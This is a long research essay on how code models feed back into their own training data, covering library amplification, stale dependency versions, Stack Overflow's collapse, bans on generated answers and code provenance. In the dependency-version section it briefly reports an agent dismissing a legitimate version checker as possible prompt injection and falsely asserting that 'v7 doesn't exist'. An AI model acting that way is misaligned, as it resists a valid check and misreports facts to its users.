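Of the studies described here, Burtch's has the best evidence that models caused the change. Even when the analysis included only contestants who had taken part before ChatGPT, and compared each with their own earlier work, the distance in wording fell by 0.032 by the first half of 2026, so newcomers can't fully explain the fall. They may explain part of it, since the overall trend implies a fall of about 0.07, though the two figures aren't strictly comparable.

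Burtch also trained a classifier to recognize model-written comments. Among submissions by the same person to the same contest, those with the highest possible classifier score were 12.5 percentage points more likely to use seed 42 than those with the lowest. This evidence is still observational. ChatGPT became available to nearly everyone at once, and seed 42 may have spread partly through contestants copying one another's public submissions.

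### Designs that could identify the cause

Staggered releases would provide a better comparison. Suppose a completion tool starts to support Python in January and Rust in July. Between December and June, the average function name in new code grows from 12.0 to 13.0 characters in Python and from 12.0 to 12.4 in Rust. The tool's estimated effect is the difference between the two changes, 1.0 − 0.4 = 0.6 characters. This method, known as difference-in-differences, assumes that names in both languages would have grown equally without the tool. As a check, Rust names should start to catch up after the July release. However, Rust programmers might already be using a chatbot, and the estimate would then cover only the tool's added effect.

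Outages of coding assistants could help researchers separate the effects of generated code from changes in people's own habits. When an assistant fails for a few hours, some of its users keep coding without it. If the code they write then still has longer names than their code from before 2022, their habits have probably changed. Researchers would have to account for people who switch to another model or wait for the service to return. They would also need to know when the code was written, because a commit made during an outage may contain work from the day before.

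Bans last longer but have their own problems. Italy blocked ChatGPT in April 2023 and its neighbours did not, so programmers in Italy can be compared with those in neighbouring countries. But users could get around the block, and it lasted only a month, which is a short time for habits to change. Open-source projects choose whether to forbid generated code, so comparing those that do with other projects brings back the problem of self-selection.

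The most informative study would randomize the suggestions. A tool's developer could randomly split its users into two equal groups, then suggest seed 42 in 90% of cases to the first group and in 50% to the second. If 42 then appeared in 70% of the first group's published scripts and 60% of the second's, a 40-point difference in the suggestions would have produced a 10-point difference in the code. The feedback strength b for this trait would be 10/40, or 0.25. None of the studies above measured it.

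The same experiment could measure imitation. If the two groups still differed by two points in scripts written with the tool turned off, habits learned from its suggestions would account for a feedback of 0.05. The developer would have to assign whole teams to one version or the other, because colleagues read and copy each other's code. Even then, b would cover only the tool's direct users and leave out the influence of their published scripts on other programmers, including those in the comparison group.

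## How model suggestions favour popular languages and libraries

Models also influence which languages and libraries people use. A library is a package of ready-made code that other programs import. Switching libraries later can mean rewriting every file that calls the old one, so the choice of library lasts longer than the choice of a variable name or a random seed.

Code models could increase the use of popular libraries in two ways. Public code contains more examples of these libraries, so a model is more likely to suggest them. The examples also cover more of their functions, so the code a model writes with them works more often. Programmers keep and publish the working code, and the next training set contains even more examples of these libraries.

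A model can increase a popular library's share of the code programmers keep, even if it uses each library as often as it appears in the training data. Suppose the model uses library A in 60% of programs and library B in 40%, and its code works 90% of the time with A and 60% of the time with B. If programmers keep only the code that works, A's share of it is 0.54/(0.54 + 0.24), or 69%, up from 60%. A low sampling temperature can widen A's lead further.

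### Two competing libraries

A small model with invented numbers shows how such a lead could grow. If A's share of existing code is s, let the share of A in newly generated code be

f(s) = s^1.5 / (s^1.5 + (1 − s)^1.5).

This raises A's odds against B to the power 1.5, which turns 60% into 65%. The exponent stands for all the sources of amplification together, and an exponent of 1 would mean exact copying. People write the rest of the new code and continue to choose A 60% of the time. If each model trains only on the latest round, of which a share λ is generated, then

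s(next) = (1 − λ)·0.6 + λ·f(s).

| Round | A's share if models write everything | λ = 0.9 | λ = 0.4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 60% | 60% | 60% |
| 1 | 65% | 64% | 62% |
| 2 | 71% | 70% | 63% |
| 3 | 80% | 76% | 64% |
| 4 | 89% | 82% | 64% |
| 5 | 96% | 88% | 64% |
| Eventually | 100% | 95% | 64% |

The leader gains only four percentage points at λ = 0.4, but it ends up with 95% of the code at λ = 0.9, even though two in five people would still choose B.

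The effect on a newcomer can be harsher. Suppose library A is new, with only 10% of existing code, but 60% of people choose it when they write without a model. At λ = 0.4, its share reaches 55% in three rounds and eventually 64%. At λ = 0.9, its share falls to about 8% and stays there, because the old library's lead in the corpus outweighs people's preference. A would have to start with about 47% to win. Starting shares can matter in this way only if λ is above two-thirds, because the feedback strength near an even split, 1.5λ, must exceed 1.

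Nobody seems to have measured the exponent for real libraries. That would require knowing a library's share of both the training set and the resulting model's output, and the studies below measure only the output.

### Success rates by language

*The Matthew Effect of AI Programming Assistants* (Gu, Liang and colleagues, 2025) measures how often models' code works in different languages. (The Matthew effect is the tendency of the rich to get richer.) The researchers asked five models to solve 3,011 problems from LeetCode, a site where programmers practise for job interviews, in each of nine languages. They submitted every answer unchanged to LeetCode's automatic judge. The table shows the percentage of answers the judge accepted from two of the models, next to the number of GitHub repositories in each language with more than 100 stars.

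| Language | Repositories | DeepSeek-V3 | Gemini 2.5 Flash |
|---|---|---|---|
| Python | 185,000 | 79.8 | 67.9 |
| JavaScript | 172,000 | 75.7 | 64.5 |
| Java | 125,000 | 79.4 | 68.6 |
| C++ | 85,000 | 78.8 | 68.6 |
| Go | 45,000 | 76.8 | 50.2 |
| C | 42,000 | 67.8 | 58.6 |
| Rust | 38,000 | 71.2 | 51.8 |
| Erlang | 1,200 | 24.3 | 1.3 |
| Racket | 450 | 20.8 | 17.1 |

Models' success rates don't rise steadily with a language's popularity. DeepSeek-V3 did slightly better in Go than in JavaScript, though JavaScript has almost four times as many of these repositories. The largest drop is in Erlang and Racket. Gu and colleagues compare a popular group (Python, C++, C, Java and JavaScript) with a less popular one (Go, Rust, Erlang and Racket). They report an average gap of 44.8 points for DeepSeek-V3, but the success rates they list give a gap of 28 points. Without Erlang and Racket, the gap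 shrinks to about 2 points for DeepSeek-V3 and 15 for Gemini 2.5 Flash.

If a strong model needs only a certain amount of code to learn a language well, the loop has a limit. It would hold back very small languages but not necessarily help Python pull ahead of Java.

Some of the failures probably came from the test itself. Gemini 2.5 Flash's programs crashed or didn't compile on 726 to 781 problems in each of Python, C++, Java and JavaScript, which suggests a common cause that has little to do with the language. Gemini 2.0 Flash got no Erlang answers accepted, even on the 765 easy problems, possibly because its answers didn't match the format LeetCode expects. All five models date from 2024 or 2025, so the gaps are probably smaller for current models.

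Gu and colleagues also tested frameworks, which are libraries that supply the overall structure of an application. They had coding tools build 17 ordinary web applications, such as a movie ticket booking system, with each of six combinations of frameworks. The experimenter wrote no code and only pasted error messages back into the tool. The tools solved most of the tasks with Vue and Spring Boot, with React and Express, and with Django, often within three attempts. Many applications with Svelte and FastAPI, or with SolidJS and Actix, took more than five attempts or never worked.

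Gu and colleagues then chose tasks where less common technologies might be the better choice, such as building a distributed database. Code using mainstream tools typically needed one or two rounds of correction, while code using niche tools often needed five to ten. They call this extra work an "AI productivity tax".

Popularity is only part of the explanation. Svelte and FastAPI each have about as many GitHub stars as Django, but Django is more than a decade older, so models probably have far more finished Django applications to learn from. Some technologies are also harder to use correctly, with or without a model. Gu and colleagues acknowledge that they can't separate the effect of AI from advantages that popular technologies already had.

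### Which libraries models choose

Many programmers leave the choice of library to the model. *A Study of LLMs' Preferences for Libraries and Programming Languages* (Twist, Harman and colleagues, 2025) gave eight models 525 Python tasks that didn't name a library. All eight used NumPy, pandas and Matplotlib most often, which handle numerical calculations, tables and charts. NumPy appeared in answers to 192 of the 305 tasks whose reference solutions didn't need it. The prompt told the models to use an external library, which may have encouraged this, but looser prompts led to similar preferences.

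Each model used 32 to 39 different libraries. Twist and colleagues consider this a lack of diversity because thousands of Python libraries are in wide use, but the reference solutions used only 34, so the tasks may not have needed more.

The models also favoured Python when starting projects it suits poorly, such as a trading platform that has to react very quickly. They used Python in 58% of cases and never used Rust, a language designed for speed and memory safety. When Twist and colleagues asked the models to rank the best languages for these projects, the rankings only weakly predicted the languages the models used, so a model can evidently rank another language above Python for a task and still write Python.

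Coding agents sometimes choose a newer tool over an older, more common one. In *What Claude Code Actually Chooses*, Ong and Vikati (2026) gave Claude Code 2,430 open-ended requests, such as "add user authentication", in four small starter projects. It chose GitHub Actions for automated builds 94% of the time and Stripe for payments 91% of the time. But for database access in a web application, the choice depended on the model. Claude Sonnet 4.5 picked Prisma in 11 of 14 responses, while the later Opus 4.6 picked Drizzle, a newer tool, in all 15. None of the three models tested ever made Redux its first choice, although Redux was long a standard way to manage data in React applications.

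Ong and Vikati's results suggest that amplification can be strong without favouring the most established tool. Opus 4.6 gave the same answer every time, but it was a different answer from the one Sonnet 4.5 had usually given. A count of examples in old code would favour Prisma and Redux. More recent training data could explain the change, as could later training in which developers reward particular solutions. Ong and Vikati point out that they can't separate a tool's quality from how often it appears in the training data.

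Newer models also write more custom code. Amplifying, a firm that sells such benchmarks to tool vendors, repeated the test in *What Fable Actually Chooses*. Claude Fable 5 wrote custom code in 21% of cases, compared with 11% for Sonnet 4.5. For caching (storing results for quick reuse), the share rose from zero to 57%.

Coding agents could reduce the use of small libraries, even if models have no preference among libraries, by writing short functions instead of importing them. A programmer might once have imported a library to read durations. An agent writes its own `parse_duration` instead, so the library loses a user and the training corpus gains another custom parser. The new function also lacks any fixes the library's maintainers had made for inputs such as "1.5h".

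In established projects, agents seldom have to choose a library. *A Study of Library Usage in Agent-Authored Pull Requests* (Twist and Zhang, 2025) examined 26,760 pull requests from 1,832 projects, and only 345 of them (1.3%) added a new library. The agents imported 3,988 different external libraries, and Twist and Zhang contrast this variety with the narrow preferences in earlier tests. But an agent that edits a React project will import React whatever it would have chosen itself, so much of the variety comes from the projects. Models probably influence the choice of library mostly in new projects, which are also where agents are most common.

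### TypeScript and the convenience loop

TypeScript became the most used language on GitHub in August 2025, overtaking Python and JavaScript. It is JavaScript with added types, or labels that state, for example, that a variable holds text. GitHub's *How AI is reshaping developer choice (and Octoverse data proves it)* attributes its rise partly to a "convenience loop". Developers notice which technologies work smoothly with AI tools and choose them again, and over time this affects which ones become popular. GitHub adds that 80% of its new developers use Copilot within their first week, so AI tools shape their idea of what is easy from the start.

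TypeScript's rise is weak evidence for a feedback loop in which models make popular languages more popular. According to Linuxiac's *TypeScript Overtakes Python to Become GitHub’s #1 Programming Language in 2025* (2025), TypeScript's contributors grew 66% in a year to 2.63 million, only about 42,000 more than Python's. It's FOSS reports that Python grew 48.8% and JavaScript 24.8%. If models mainly promoted the languages with the most existing code, JavaScript should have grown more relative to TypeScript.

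Another reason, according to GitHub, is that types give a model more information about what a correct program can contain. If a variable holds text, the model can rule out every operation that doesn't apply to text. This advantage comes from the language's design and would exist even if TypeScript were rare. Framework defaults offer a further explanation, because the setup tools of many web frameworks now create TypeScript projects unless the user chooses otherwise. A programmer who accepts the default adds to TypeScript's total without comparing it with alternatives.

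GitHub's figures can't separate these explanations, because they don't compare developers who use AI tools with similar developers who don't. GitHub also sells Copilot, so it has a commercial interest in the idea that AI tools shape developers' choices.

Some much smaller technologies have grown quickly anyway. Linuxiac reports growth of 194% for Luau, the scripting language of the game platform Roblox, and 108% for Typst, a language for typesetting documents. People who make Roblox games have little choice of language, so weak model support may not have deterred them.

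The TIOBE index, a monthly ranking of programming languages, shows similar exceptions in 2026. *Indice TIOBE d'octobre 2026* (2026) reports that Julia, a language for scientific computing, returned to the top 20 in October after three years. Rust held tenth place, up from thirteenth in June 2025. Slashdot's *Programming Language Popularity Increases for R, Julia, and Rust (but Not Go)* (2026) reports that R, used mainly for statistics, overtook the database language SQL.

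These examples show that some smaller languages can still grow when programmers use models, but they don't show how fast those languages would have grown without models. TIOBE bases its ranking on signals such as the numbers of skilled engineers and courses, not on the amount of new code. High growth rates are also easier to reach from a small base. On GitHub, nearly 80% of new repositories use six languages, according to It's FOSS.

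### Whether looking things up helps

Agents can now read current documentation and search the web, so they don't have to rely on what they learned in training. This could weaken the loop, since a new library would need good documentation more than it needed thousands of existing programs.

*LLMs Meet Library Evolution* (2024) tested whether code completion models suggested deprecated functions, which a library's maintainers advise against using and often plan to remove. All the models it evaluated did, and how often they did depended partly on the surrounding code. Old code contains many calls to deprecated functions, and their replacements can appear only in newer code.

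In *YUL*, Sharma, Reyes and Monperrus (2026) measured a related problem, which is how often current agents choose outdated package versions. They wrote 60 tasks based on popular packages, without naming them, and ran each task three times. They counted a version as stale if the project's settings didn't allow the latest release. Claude Opus 5.5 chose a stale version in 29% of the valid runs, and DeepSeek V4.1 Flash in 39%.

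The rate of outdated versions depended heavily on whether the agent looked up the version. In Python and JavaScript, the rate was zero for both agents, mainly because they used installation commands that fetch the latest release. GitHub Actions has no such command, so both agents wrote version numbers from memory, and these were out of date in all 60 runs. They typically asked for version 4 of a component whose latest release was 7.0.1. Excluding GitHub Actions, the overall rates were 10% for Opus and 22% for DeepSeek.

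The same pattern appears in Java, because agents have to decide for themselves whether to check for newer versions. Opus looked in the main Java package registry in 24 of 30 runs and chose a stale version in six. DeepSeek looked in only 14 runs and chose a stale version in 19. The agents chose some old versions deliberately, for instance because the newest release didn't work with the software on the machine.

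Automatic checks can fix most of the remaining cases. Sharma and colleagues built a tool that checks every version an agent declares against the registry and blocks stale ones. With it, Opus ended up with the latest release in 93% of the runs in which it first chose a stale one, and DeepSeek did so in 96%. However, in nine of DeepSeek's 30 GitHub Actions runs, its reasoning raised the possibility that the tool's message was a prompt injection (an instruction planted by an attacker), and in one run it wrote that "v7 doesn't exist".

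Old versions can have known security flaws. In *Towards a Benchmark for Dependency Decision-Making*, Singla, Çakar and colleagues (2026) studied 117,062 dependency changes in pull requests by agents and people. Agents chose a version with a known vulnerability in 2.46% of cases. On a measure of net security impact, agents' changes scored −98 overall, while people's scored +1,316. The size of each total depends on how many changes the group made, but the opposite signs suggest that people's changes improved security overall and agents' changes didn't.

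These measurements show that looking things up can almost eliminate outdated versions, but they don't measure whether it changes which library an agent chooses. An agent can get a package's latest version from a registry only after deciding to use that package. A web search could turn up a better alternative, but search results also tend to favour libraries that people have written a lot about. The framework tests by Gu and colleagues suggest that agents can get many niche tools to work by responding to errors, though this takes more attempts than with popular tools.

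Stale versions can also make new training data misleading. If an agent specifies version 4 in a file it writes in October 2026, a crawler will later collect that file as recent code. A model builder who favours recent files to keep a model up to date would include it, and the next model would be trained on new examples of a version that was already three major releases behind. Dependency bots propose updates, but only after the old version has reached the repository, and somebody still has to merge their pull requests.

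## The decline of Stack Overflow as a source of human answers

When a new library release broke old code, the first programmers to notice often described the problem on Stack Overflow, and others posted fixes that anyone could read. Most programmers who notice such a problem now ask an AI assistant in private, which reduces the supply of fresh human data that the mixture formulas depend on.

### Counting the questions

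Programmers asked 207,204 questions on Stack Overflow in March 2014, the site's busiest month, and 1,442 in July 2026, according to PPC Land, a marketing news site. The figures come from the Stack Exchange Data Explorer, a public tool for querying the site's database. Cornelißen (2026), in *Stack Overflow unter 1.000 Fragen im Monat*, used the same tool and found 109,120 questions in November 2022, when ChatGPT came out, and 969 in September 2026.

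Published counts for the same month often differ because the Data Explorer leaves out questions that were deleted before the query was run. By mid-August, Huxiu's *Stack Overflow月度新提问量降至1304个，AI工具与社区文化导致衰退* (2026) put the July figure at 1,304, a tenth lower than PPC Land had reported a week earlier. An older snapshot used in Simov Labs' *Data Intelligence Report* (2026) gives 209,224 for March 2014. PPC Land points out that old questions have had more time to be deleted, so the true decline is probably a little steeper than the counts show.

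Some reports also use figures from unfinished months. Slashdot's *Stack Overflow Went From 200,000 Monthly Questions To Nearly Zero* gave a figure of about 300 questions, apparently from the first days of January 2026, but the total for the full month was 2,910.

But deletion can only lower a count, and some counts have gone up.

| Month | PPC Land, August 2026 | Cornelißen, October 2026 |
|---|---|---|
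| March 2014 | 207,204 | 207,169 |
| December 2024 | 17,938 | 17,915 |
| December 2025 | 3,314 | 4,166 |
| June 2026 | 1,076 | 1,705 |

The increases are all in recent months. Somebody may have restored deleted questions, or the database may have started to count a type of post that it previously left out, but neither source explains the change. The discrepancy makes the small month-to-month movements of 2026 hard to interpret. For example, PPC Land noted a 34% rise from June to July, but the later figure for June would make it a fall. Both sets of counts put June 2026 more than 99% below the peak, so the long-term picture is the same.

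### A decline that began before ChatGPT

The Pragmatic Engineer's *Stack overflow is almost dead* dates the start of the decline to around 2014, long before chatbots could write code. Many users blame the moderators, who close questions they consider duplicate, too vague or off-topic. PPC Land cites research which found that 49% of 968 posts by new users met obstacles such as closure, no reply or an unexplained negative score. The Pragmatic Engineer's *Are LLMs making StackOverflow irrelevant?* says that programmers also turned to video and, from about 2020, to more relaxed groups on Discord and Telegram, while Stack Overflow hardly changed its product.

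These explanations account for part of the fall. Annual question totals stayed above two million until 2017, then dropped to 1.86 million in 2020 and 1.34 million in 2022, a decline of about 15% a year between 2020 and 2022. If that rate had continued, programmers would have asked about 817,000 questions in 2025, but they asked only 108,981. By this estimate, the older trend explains roughly 40% of the drop in annual questions between 2022 and 2025. That share is probably too high, because the pandemic raised the 2020 total and made the later decline look steeper.

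### Measuring ChatGPT's effect

*Large language models reduce public knowledge sharing on online Q&A platforms* (del Rio-Chanona, Laurentsyeva and Wachs, 2024) compares Stack Overflow with four similar sites that ChatGPT should have affected less, to separate ChatGPT's effect from the older decline. Two of the sites are about mathematics, which ChatGPT was bad at in early 2023. Users of the other two, the Russian version of Stack Overflow and the Chinese programming site Segmentfault, had no official access to ChatGPT.

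Using difference-in-differences, they found that posts on Stack Overflow (questions and answers together) fell by an average of 15% relative to the other sites over the first six months. Questions alone fell by an average of 10%, but that estimate was only marginally significant. The gap for all posts reached about 25% by the end of April 2023. They regard 25% as a lower bound because people on the comparison sites used ChatGPT too. If ChatGPT had cut posting there by 5%, the true fall on Stack Overflow would have been 1 − 0.75 · 0.95, or about 29%.

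*Can ChatGPT Kill User-Generated Q&A Platforms?* uses several designs and finds similar declines in questions, averaging 14.09% and reaching 27.88% by May 2023. *The consequences of generative AI for online knowledge communities* (Burtch, Lee and Chen, 2024) compares questions on 50 popular topics with those from the same months a year earlier and also finds a marked drop. It estimates that daily visits to Stack Overflow fell about 12% below the level predicted from traffic to other large websites.

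Burtch and colleagues found no such decline in programming communities on Reddit, which they attribute to the stronger social ties there. The contrast also fits the complaints about moderation, because people who felt unwelcome on Stack Overflow had little reason to stay once they could ask elsewhere. The two explanations may therefore complement each other.

Clean comparisons became impossible after mid-2023, as models improved at mathematics and spread to Russia and China, so del Rio-Chanona and colleagues didn't extend their estimate. Han, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *The Uneven Decline of Collective Knowledge Production*, instead projected forward the trend from the two years before ChatGPT. By November 2025, the number of questions about 30 programming languages was roughly 80% below that projection. Because this method doesn't use comparison sites, the 80% also includes the effects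 of everything else that happened after 2022, such as the moderators' strike in the summer of 2023.

Stack Overflow's decline reinforces itself. As fewer people read the site, experts gain less recognition from answering, and the loss of their answers gives people another reason to ask a chatbot. Del Rio-Chanona and colleagues found that experienced users cut back on answers more than on questions. The News International's *AI is driving experts away from online communities, research finds* (2026) describes a University of Auckland study that followed 24,304 contributors for 17 months and found that those with high reputations were withdrawing at an accelerating rate.

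Burtch and colleagues, however, conclude that newcomers were the most likely to leave, based on a rise in the average age of accounts asking questions. Del Rio-Chanona and colleagues found that posting fell by only 8% among first-time posters and by 22% among people with 11 to 100 earlier posts. Some of this disagreement may arise because the first study measures experience by account age and the second by number of earlier posts. Someone who opened an account years ago and has never posted would therefore be established in the first study and new in the second.

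### Harder questions, but far fewer of them

The decline in questions would matter less if it were limited to repetitive ones. In a working paper described by Knowledge at Wharton, Neha Sharma and Simin Li analysed about 9.3 million questions from 2018 to 2023. They call a question novel if its tags (the topic labels that users attach) had never appeared together before. After ChatGPT's release, questions with familiar combinations fell by 13.4%, or 10,669 a month, while those with new combinations rose by 3.9%, or 1,672 a month. Seven months after the release, novel questions made up 40.9% of the total. The measure is rough, since an ordinary question about dates counts as novel if it is also tagged with a recently released library.

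Han and colleagues found a similar shift towards difficult questions. In their sample of Python questions, the share classified as advanced rose from 15% to 53.8%, while the share classified as basic fell from about a third to 6.7%. They used a language model to classify the questions and checked it against the 124 questions, out of 324, on which four human annotators had agreed. Questions that people disagree on are probably harder for a model too, so the check may overstate the model's accuracy. The complexity of the code in the questions, which they could calculate without a model, rose by only about 5% relative to its earlier trend. *Stack Overflow Is Not Dead Yet* (2025) also finds that questions became longer and harder.

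Researchers disagree about whether the remaining posts are better. Del Rio-Chanona and colleagues found almost no change in the votes that posts received in their first five weeks, whereas *Can ChatGPT Kill User-Generated Q&A Platforms?* reports a substantial rise in average quality, partly because simple and poor questions disappeared. Votes may not reflect such a change because fewer readers can judge a difficult question.

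By 2026 Stack Overflow received so few questions that the share that were novel or advanced hardly mattered. Sharma and Li's figures imply about 43,000 novel questions a month before ChatGPT. Even if every question in September 2026 had been novel, the number of novel questions would have fallen by 98%. If the Python shares held for the whole site, advanced questions fell from about 16,000 in November 2022 to 2,200 in December 2025. The early studies were right that people kept bringing unusual problems to Stack Overflow, but this lasted only while models couldn't solve them.

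The decline was steepest in popular languages, which had the most training data. This slightly offsets the advantage that popular technologies have in the corpus. The effect is small because models already have plenty of examples in these languages, but they lack material on things that didn't exist when they were trained. Questions tagged with OpenAI's API grew from 0.008% to 0.150% of the Python questions that Han and colleagues studied, presumably because ChatGPT's training data contained little about it.

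### What training sets lose

Suppose version 7 of a library renames a setting, and programs written for version 6 stop working. On Stack Overflow, someone would post the error message with the code that caused it. One answer might recommend going back to version 6, and another might give the new name. If a comment pointed out that the second fix fails on Windows, the answer's author could correct it, and readers could vote it to the top. A model trained on the page would get the error, two possible fixes, a reason to prefer one and a date. If the programmer asks an agent instead, the repository records only the changed line.

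People routinely corrected answers. Liu (2026), in *Where Language-Model Vocabulary Rose on Stack Exchange*, examined 170 other sites in the network and found that, on the median site, about 32% of answers were revised within 30 days of posting, mostly by the people who wrote them. Developers can also use votes for training, by pairing a highly rated answer with a poorly rated one to the same question and training a model to prefer the first.

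Stack Overflow's archive still holds about 24 million questions and 36 million answers, but it is ageing. The 12,322 questions from the first seven months of 2026 increased the number of questions by only about 0.05%, so the archive contains very little about software released that year.

Model builders can partly replace Stack Overflow answers by using documentation, which lists new settings, and by running programs to see whether a fix works. But they can't learn from either which changes confuse people, or which of two working fixes experienced programmers would choose. No one knows how much the missing information affects the finished model. Finding out would require training two otherwise identical models, one with a few years of Stack Overflow posts and one without, and testing both on software released during those years.

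### From public answers to private logs

Developers still have the exchanges missing from Stack Overflow, mostly with AI assistants. *A look back before we look forward* (Stack Overflow, 2026) reports that the share of developers using AI tools in the company's survey rose from 44% in 2023 to 79% in 2025. A conversation with an assistant contains the question, the failing code, the proposed fix and often a complaint that the fix didn't work. The company that runs the assistant may keep all of this, but nobody else can read it.

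On 24 April 2026, GitHub began using such records from its Copilot assistant to train models. The change applies to users on the Free, Pro and Pro+ plans who don't opt out, but not to those on the Business and Enterprise plans. GitHub may collect prompts, the code around the cursor, file names, ratings, and the suggestions that users accept or modify. It had already trained on data from Microsoft employees. GitHub says this led them to accept more suggestions in several languages, but doesn't say how many more.

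GitHub doesn't train on the stored contents of private repositories (code "at rest"). But when someone uses Copilot in a private repository, the code sent to the model counts as interaction data. According to GitHub's *Updates to our Privacy Statement and Terms of Service* (2026), opting out stops collection only from that point on. Code that public crawlers can't reach can therefore influence a model that later writes public code.

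Logs from coding assistants are better for some purposes than anything on GitHub or Stack Overflow. If a programmer accepts a `parse_duration` function suggested by the model and then changes its search pattern to handle "1.5h", the log can contain both the mistake and the repair, whereas a crawler would find only the final version. The log can also show which text came from the model and which from a person, which public files rarely do.

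The logs are a less reliable record of whether code is correct, though. If the programmer doesn't notice the problem with "1.5h", the log records a success. On Stack Overflow, a stranger could point out the flaw under the answer two years later. A higher acceptance rate shows that programmers like the suggestions, which is only loosely related to whether the code is right. The exemption for business plans probably also skews the data towards students and hobbyists, who may catch fewer mistakes.

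Developers of open models have the most to lose from Stack Overflow's decline. Han and colleagues note that LLaMA, an early model with downloadable weights, and models trained on The Pile used data from Stack Exchange, which was available to university groups and large companies on the same terms. GitHub may share Copilot data with its affiliates, including Microsoft, but says it won't give that data to outside model providers. Del Rio-Chanona and colleagues warn that this kind of advantage compounds, because a popular assistant collects more feedback, improves, and draws still more questions away from public sites.

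Companies that publish their weights can run their own assistant and collect its logs. This is harder for projects that also publish their training data, since they could hardly release private conversations. They can train on answers generated by a closed model, but those come without the users' reactions.

### Keeping generated answers out

Stack Overflow's volunteer moderators banned ChatGPT answers on 5 December 2022, five days after its release. Stack Overflow's *Policy* (2026) forbids all generative AI in posts, even for rewording an answer that a person wrote. It explains that too many generated answers were wrong but looked plausible, that people posted thousands of them, and that an expert had to read each one carefully to check it. The ban began as a temporary measure, and the company later let each site in the Stack Exchange network choose its own rule. Techzine reports that the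 company has since tried out AI features, including an assistant that helps users write questions.

If Stack Overflow's ban on AI-generated answers works, it helps anyone who trains on the site by keeping one source mostly human. The ban's effect is hard to measure from Stack Overflow data alone, because ChatGPT was released the same week. *Unraveling the Impact* compares the site with a programming forum on Reddit and finds that after the ban, answers became longer and received more upvotes, while the numbers of questions, answers and first-time contributors fell. ChatGPT alone could have caused the drop in posts.

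Other Stack Exchange sites offer a better test because only some of them adopted bans. Wang and Zheng (2024), in *Can Banning AI-generated Content Save User-Generated Q&A Platforms?*, found that bans reduced the number and quality of both questions and answers. They suggest that human answers of even lower average quality partly replaced the banned ones. Ma, He and colleagues (2026), in *The Double-edged Effect of Banning Generative AI on Online Question-and-Answer Communities*, found that bans increased the number of questions but reduced the proportion that got a satisfactory answer in time. They saw both effects only on sites outside science, technology, engineering and mathematics. Both studies suggest that bans leave more questions unresolved, but the second gives little reason to expect this on a programming site.

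Generated text has probably been posted in many places despite the rules. Liu counted how often 56 words that language models overuse, such as "crucial" and "ensure", appeared in 3.8 million answers on the 170 sites. From the spring of 2023, these words were about 14% more common than their earlier trend predicted, while none of 1,000 comparison lists of ordinary words rose more than about 7%. Relative to comparison words, the increase was about 29% on the third of sites where people had revised answers least often, and there was no increase on the third where they had revised answers most often. The increase was smaller on sites where people more often revised their own answers, but editing may not be the cause, because the pattern also appears among answers that nobody edited. Liu couldn't observe model use, and people on the heavily revised sites may have used models less.

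A 14% rise in these words doesn't mean that models wrote 14% of the answers. If generated answers used the words three times as often as human ones, a generated share of 7% would produce that rise. If they used them ten times as often, a share of less than 2% would be enough. Liu left out Stack Overflow and had no record of which sites had a ban, so the study can't show how well Stack Overflow's ban works. But the result is a reason to be cautious about treating recent posts as purely human, as Han and colleagues do.

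### Selling the archive

Stack Overflow also tries to earn money from its answers. In May 2024 it agreed to give OpenAI access to them through its API. Some contributors altered or deleted their answers in protest. The Verge's *Stack Overflow is feeding programmers’ answers to AI* reports that moderators restored the posts. *Stack Overflow bans users en masse for rebelling against OpenAI partnership* describes bans for users who had deleted their answers. The company now advertises data licensing as one of its main products.

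Stack Overflow's bargaining position is weak because contributors publish under Creative Commons licences, which let anyone reuse a post if they credit the author and share adaptations on the same terms. PPC Land argues that the site now receives too few new questions for them to be worth much as a product. Burtch and colleagues warned in 2024 that falling participation could undermine data-licensing agreements.

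The company's senior vice-president of community, quoted in Slashdot's *Stack Overflow* (2026), replied that people who report the site's death confuse a change in how people access knowledge with the disappearance of that knowledge. This is a fair point about the archive, which people and models still use. But licensing hasn't revived the supply of new questions, which fell by 73% in the first full year after the OpenAI deal.

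## Recording and detecting the origin of code

To keep a large share of human-written code in a training set, or just to measure that share, a developer has to find out which code people wrote without a model. Stack Overflow tries to keep out model-written code by banning it. For code from GitHub, the developer needs provenance, a record of who or what wrote a piece of code, with which tool and when. Without that record, the developer can only infer the origin from the code itself.

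### Snapshots from before the models

The simplest evidence of origin is a date. ChatGPT did not exist in 2019, so a copy of GitHub made that year contains only code from people and conventional generators. Software Heritage keeps such copies and records when it visited each repository. It identifies each file by a cryptographic hash calculated from the file's contents. If a file crawled in 2026 has the same hash as one archived in 2019, the two contain the same text. But changing a single space changes the hash, so finding edited copies requires a search for near-duplicates.

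The date has to come from the archive rather than the commit. Tamura and Tsugawa point out that people can set a commit's author date to anything, either when they create the commit or when they rewrite the project's history. Code that an agent wrote last week can therefore carry a date from 2015.

How old a snapshot has to be depends on how much model-written code the developer will accept. The 2022 version of The Stack predates ChatGPT but not the first code completion tools. The 2023 version, drawn from Software Heritage, includes months of code written with ChatGPT's help.

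Old snapshots keep their labels regardless of later changes on GitHub, but their code becomes outdated. Adding the same old data in every round of training may also only delay the models' decline, as Alemohammad and colleagues found with image models.

A snapshot from 2018 may be more useful for testing detectors. Every function in it that a detector attributes to a model is a mistake, so the share of functions flagged is the detector's false positive rate, at least for code in the style of 2018.

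### Marks in the commit history

The most common labels on newer code are those that coding agents leave in commits, though users can turn them off. Besides co-author lines, Robbes and colleagues describe agents that appear in the commit's author field or add a line such as "Generated by: Claude". Agents don't always follow the usual format exactly, so a search can miss some of these labels.

The marks are also easy to lose by accident. Squashing a pull request combines all its commits into one. If an agent made four of the ten commits, it appears to have helped with all of the code if the combined message keeps its co-author line, and with none of it if somebody cuts that line to shorten the message.

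Editing and copying can also obscure the origin of code. Git's `blame` command attributes each line to the last commit that changed it, so a person who re-indents 300 lines that an agent wrote appears to be their author. A programmer who pastes a function such as `parse_duration` into another project copies the text without its commit history.

### The Linux kernel's disclosure rule

A project can require contributors to disclose their use of models, but the rule works only if someone wants the information enough to enforce it. The Linux kernel project had such a rule and dropped it in 2026.

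In 2025, kernel developers disagreed about how much help from a model should require disclosure, according to the Linux news site LWN. One suggestion was to disclose any algorithm that a model had created. The project later introduced an "Assisted-by" line that named the agent, the model version and any specialized analysis tools. According to the patch *docs: add an Assisted-by mention to submitting-patches.rst*, leaving the line out "may impede the acceptance of your work".

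By July 2026 some developers wanted to drop the requirement. Jeff Layton, quoted in Pinchart (2026), argued that not everyone followed it, that it gave model companies free advertising, and that nobody had explained what the data were for. The senior maintainer Greg Kroah-Hartman wanted to keep the line because reviewers should evaluate a patch differently if a model helped to write it. He also knew of companies that refused to let the model's name appear. Brauner (2026) proposed the shorter "Assisted-by: LLM", and the Linux kernel documentation's *AI Coding Assistants* adopted it.

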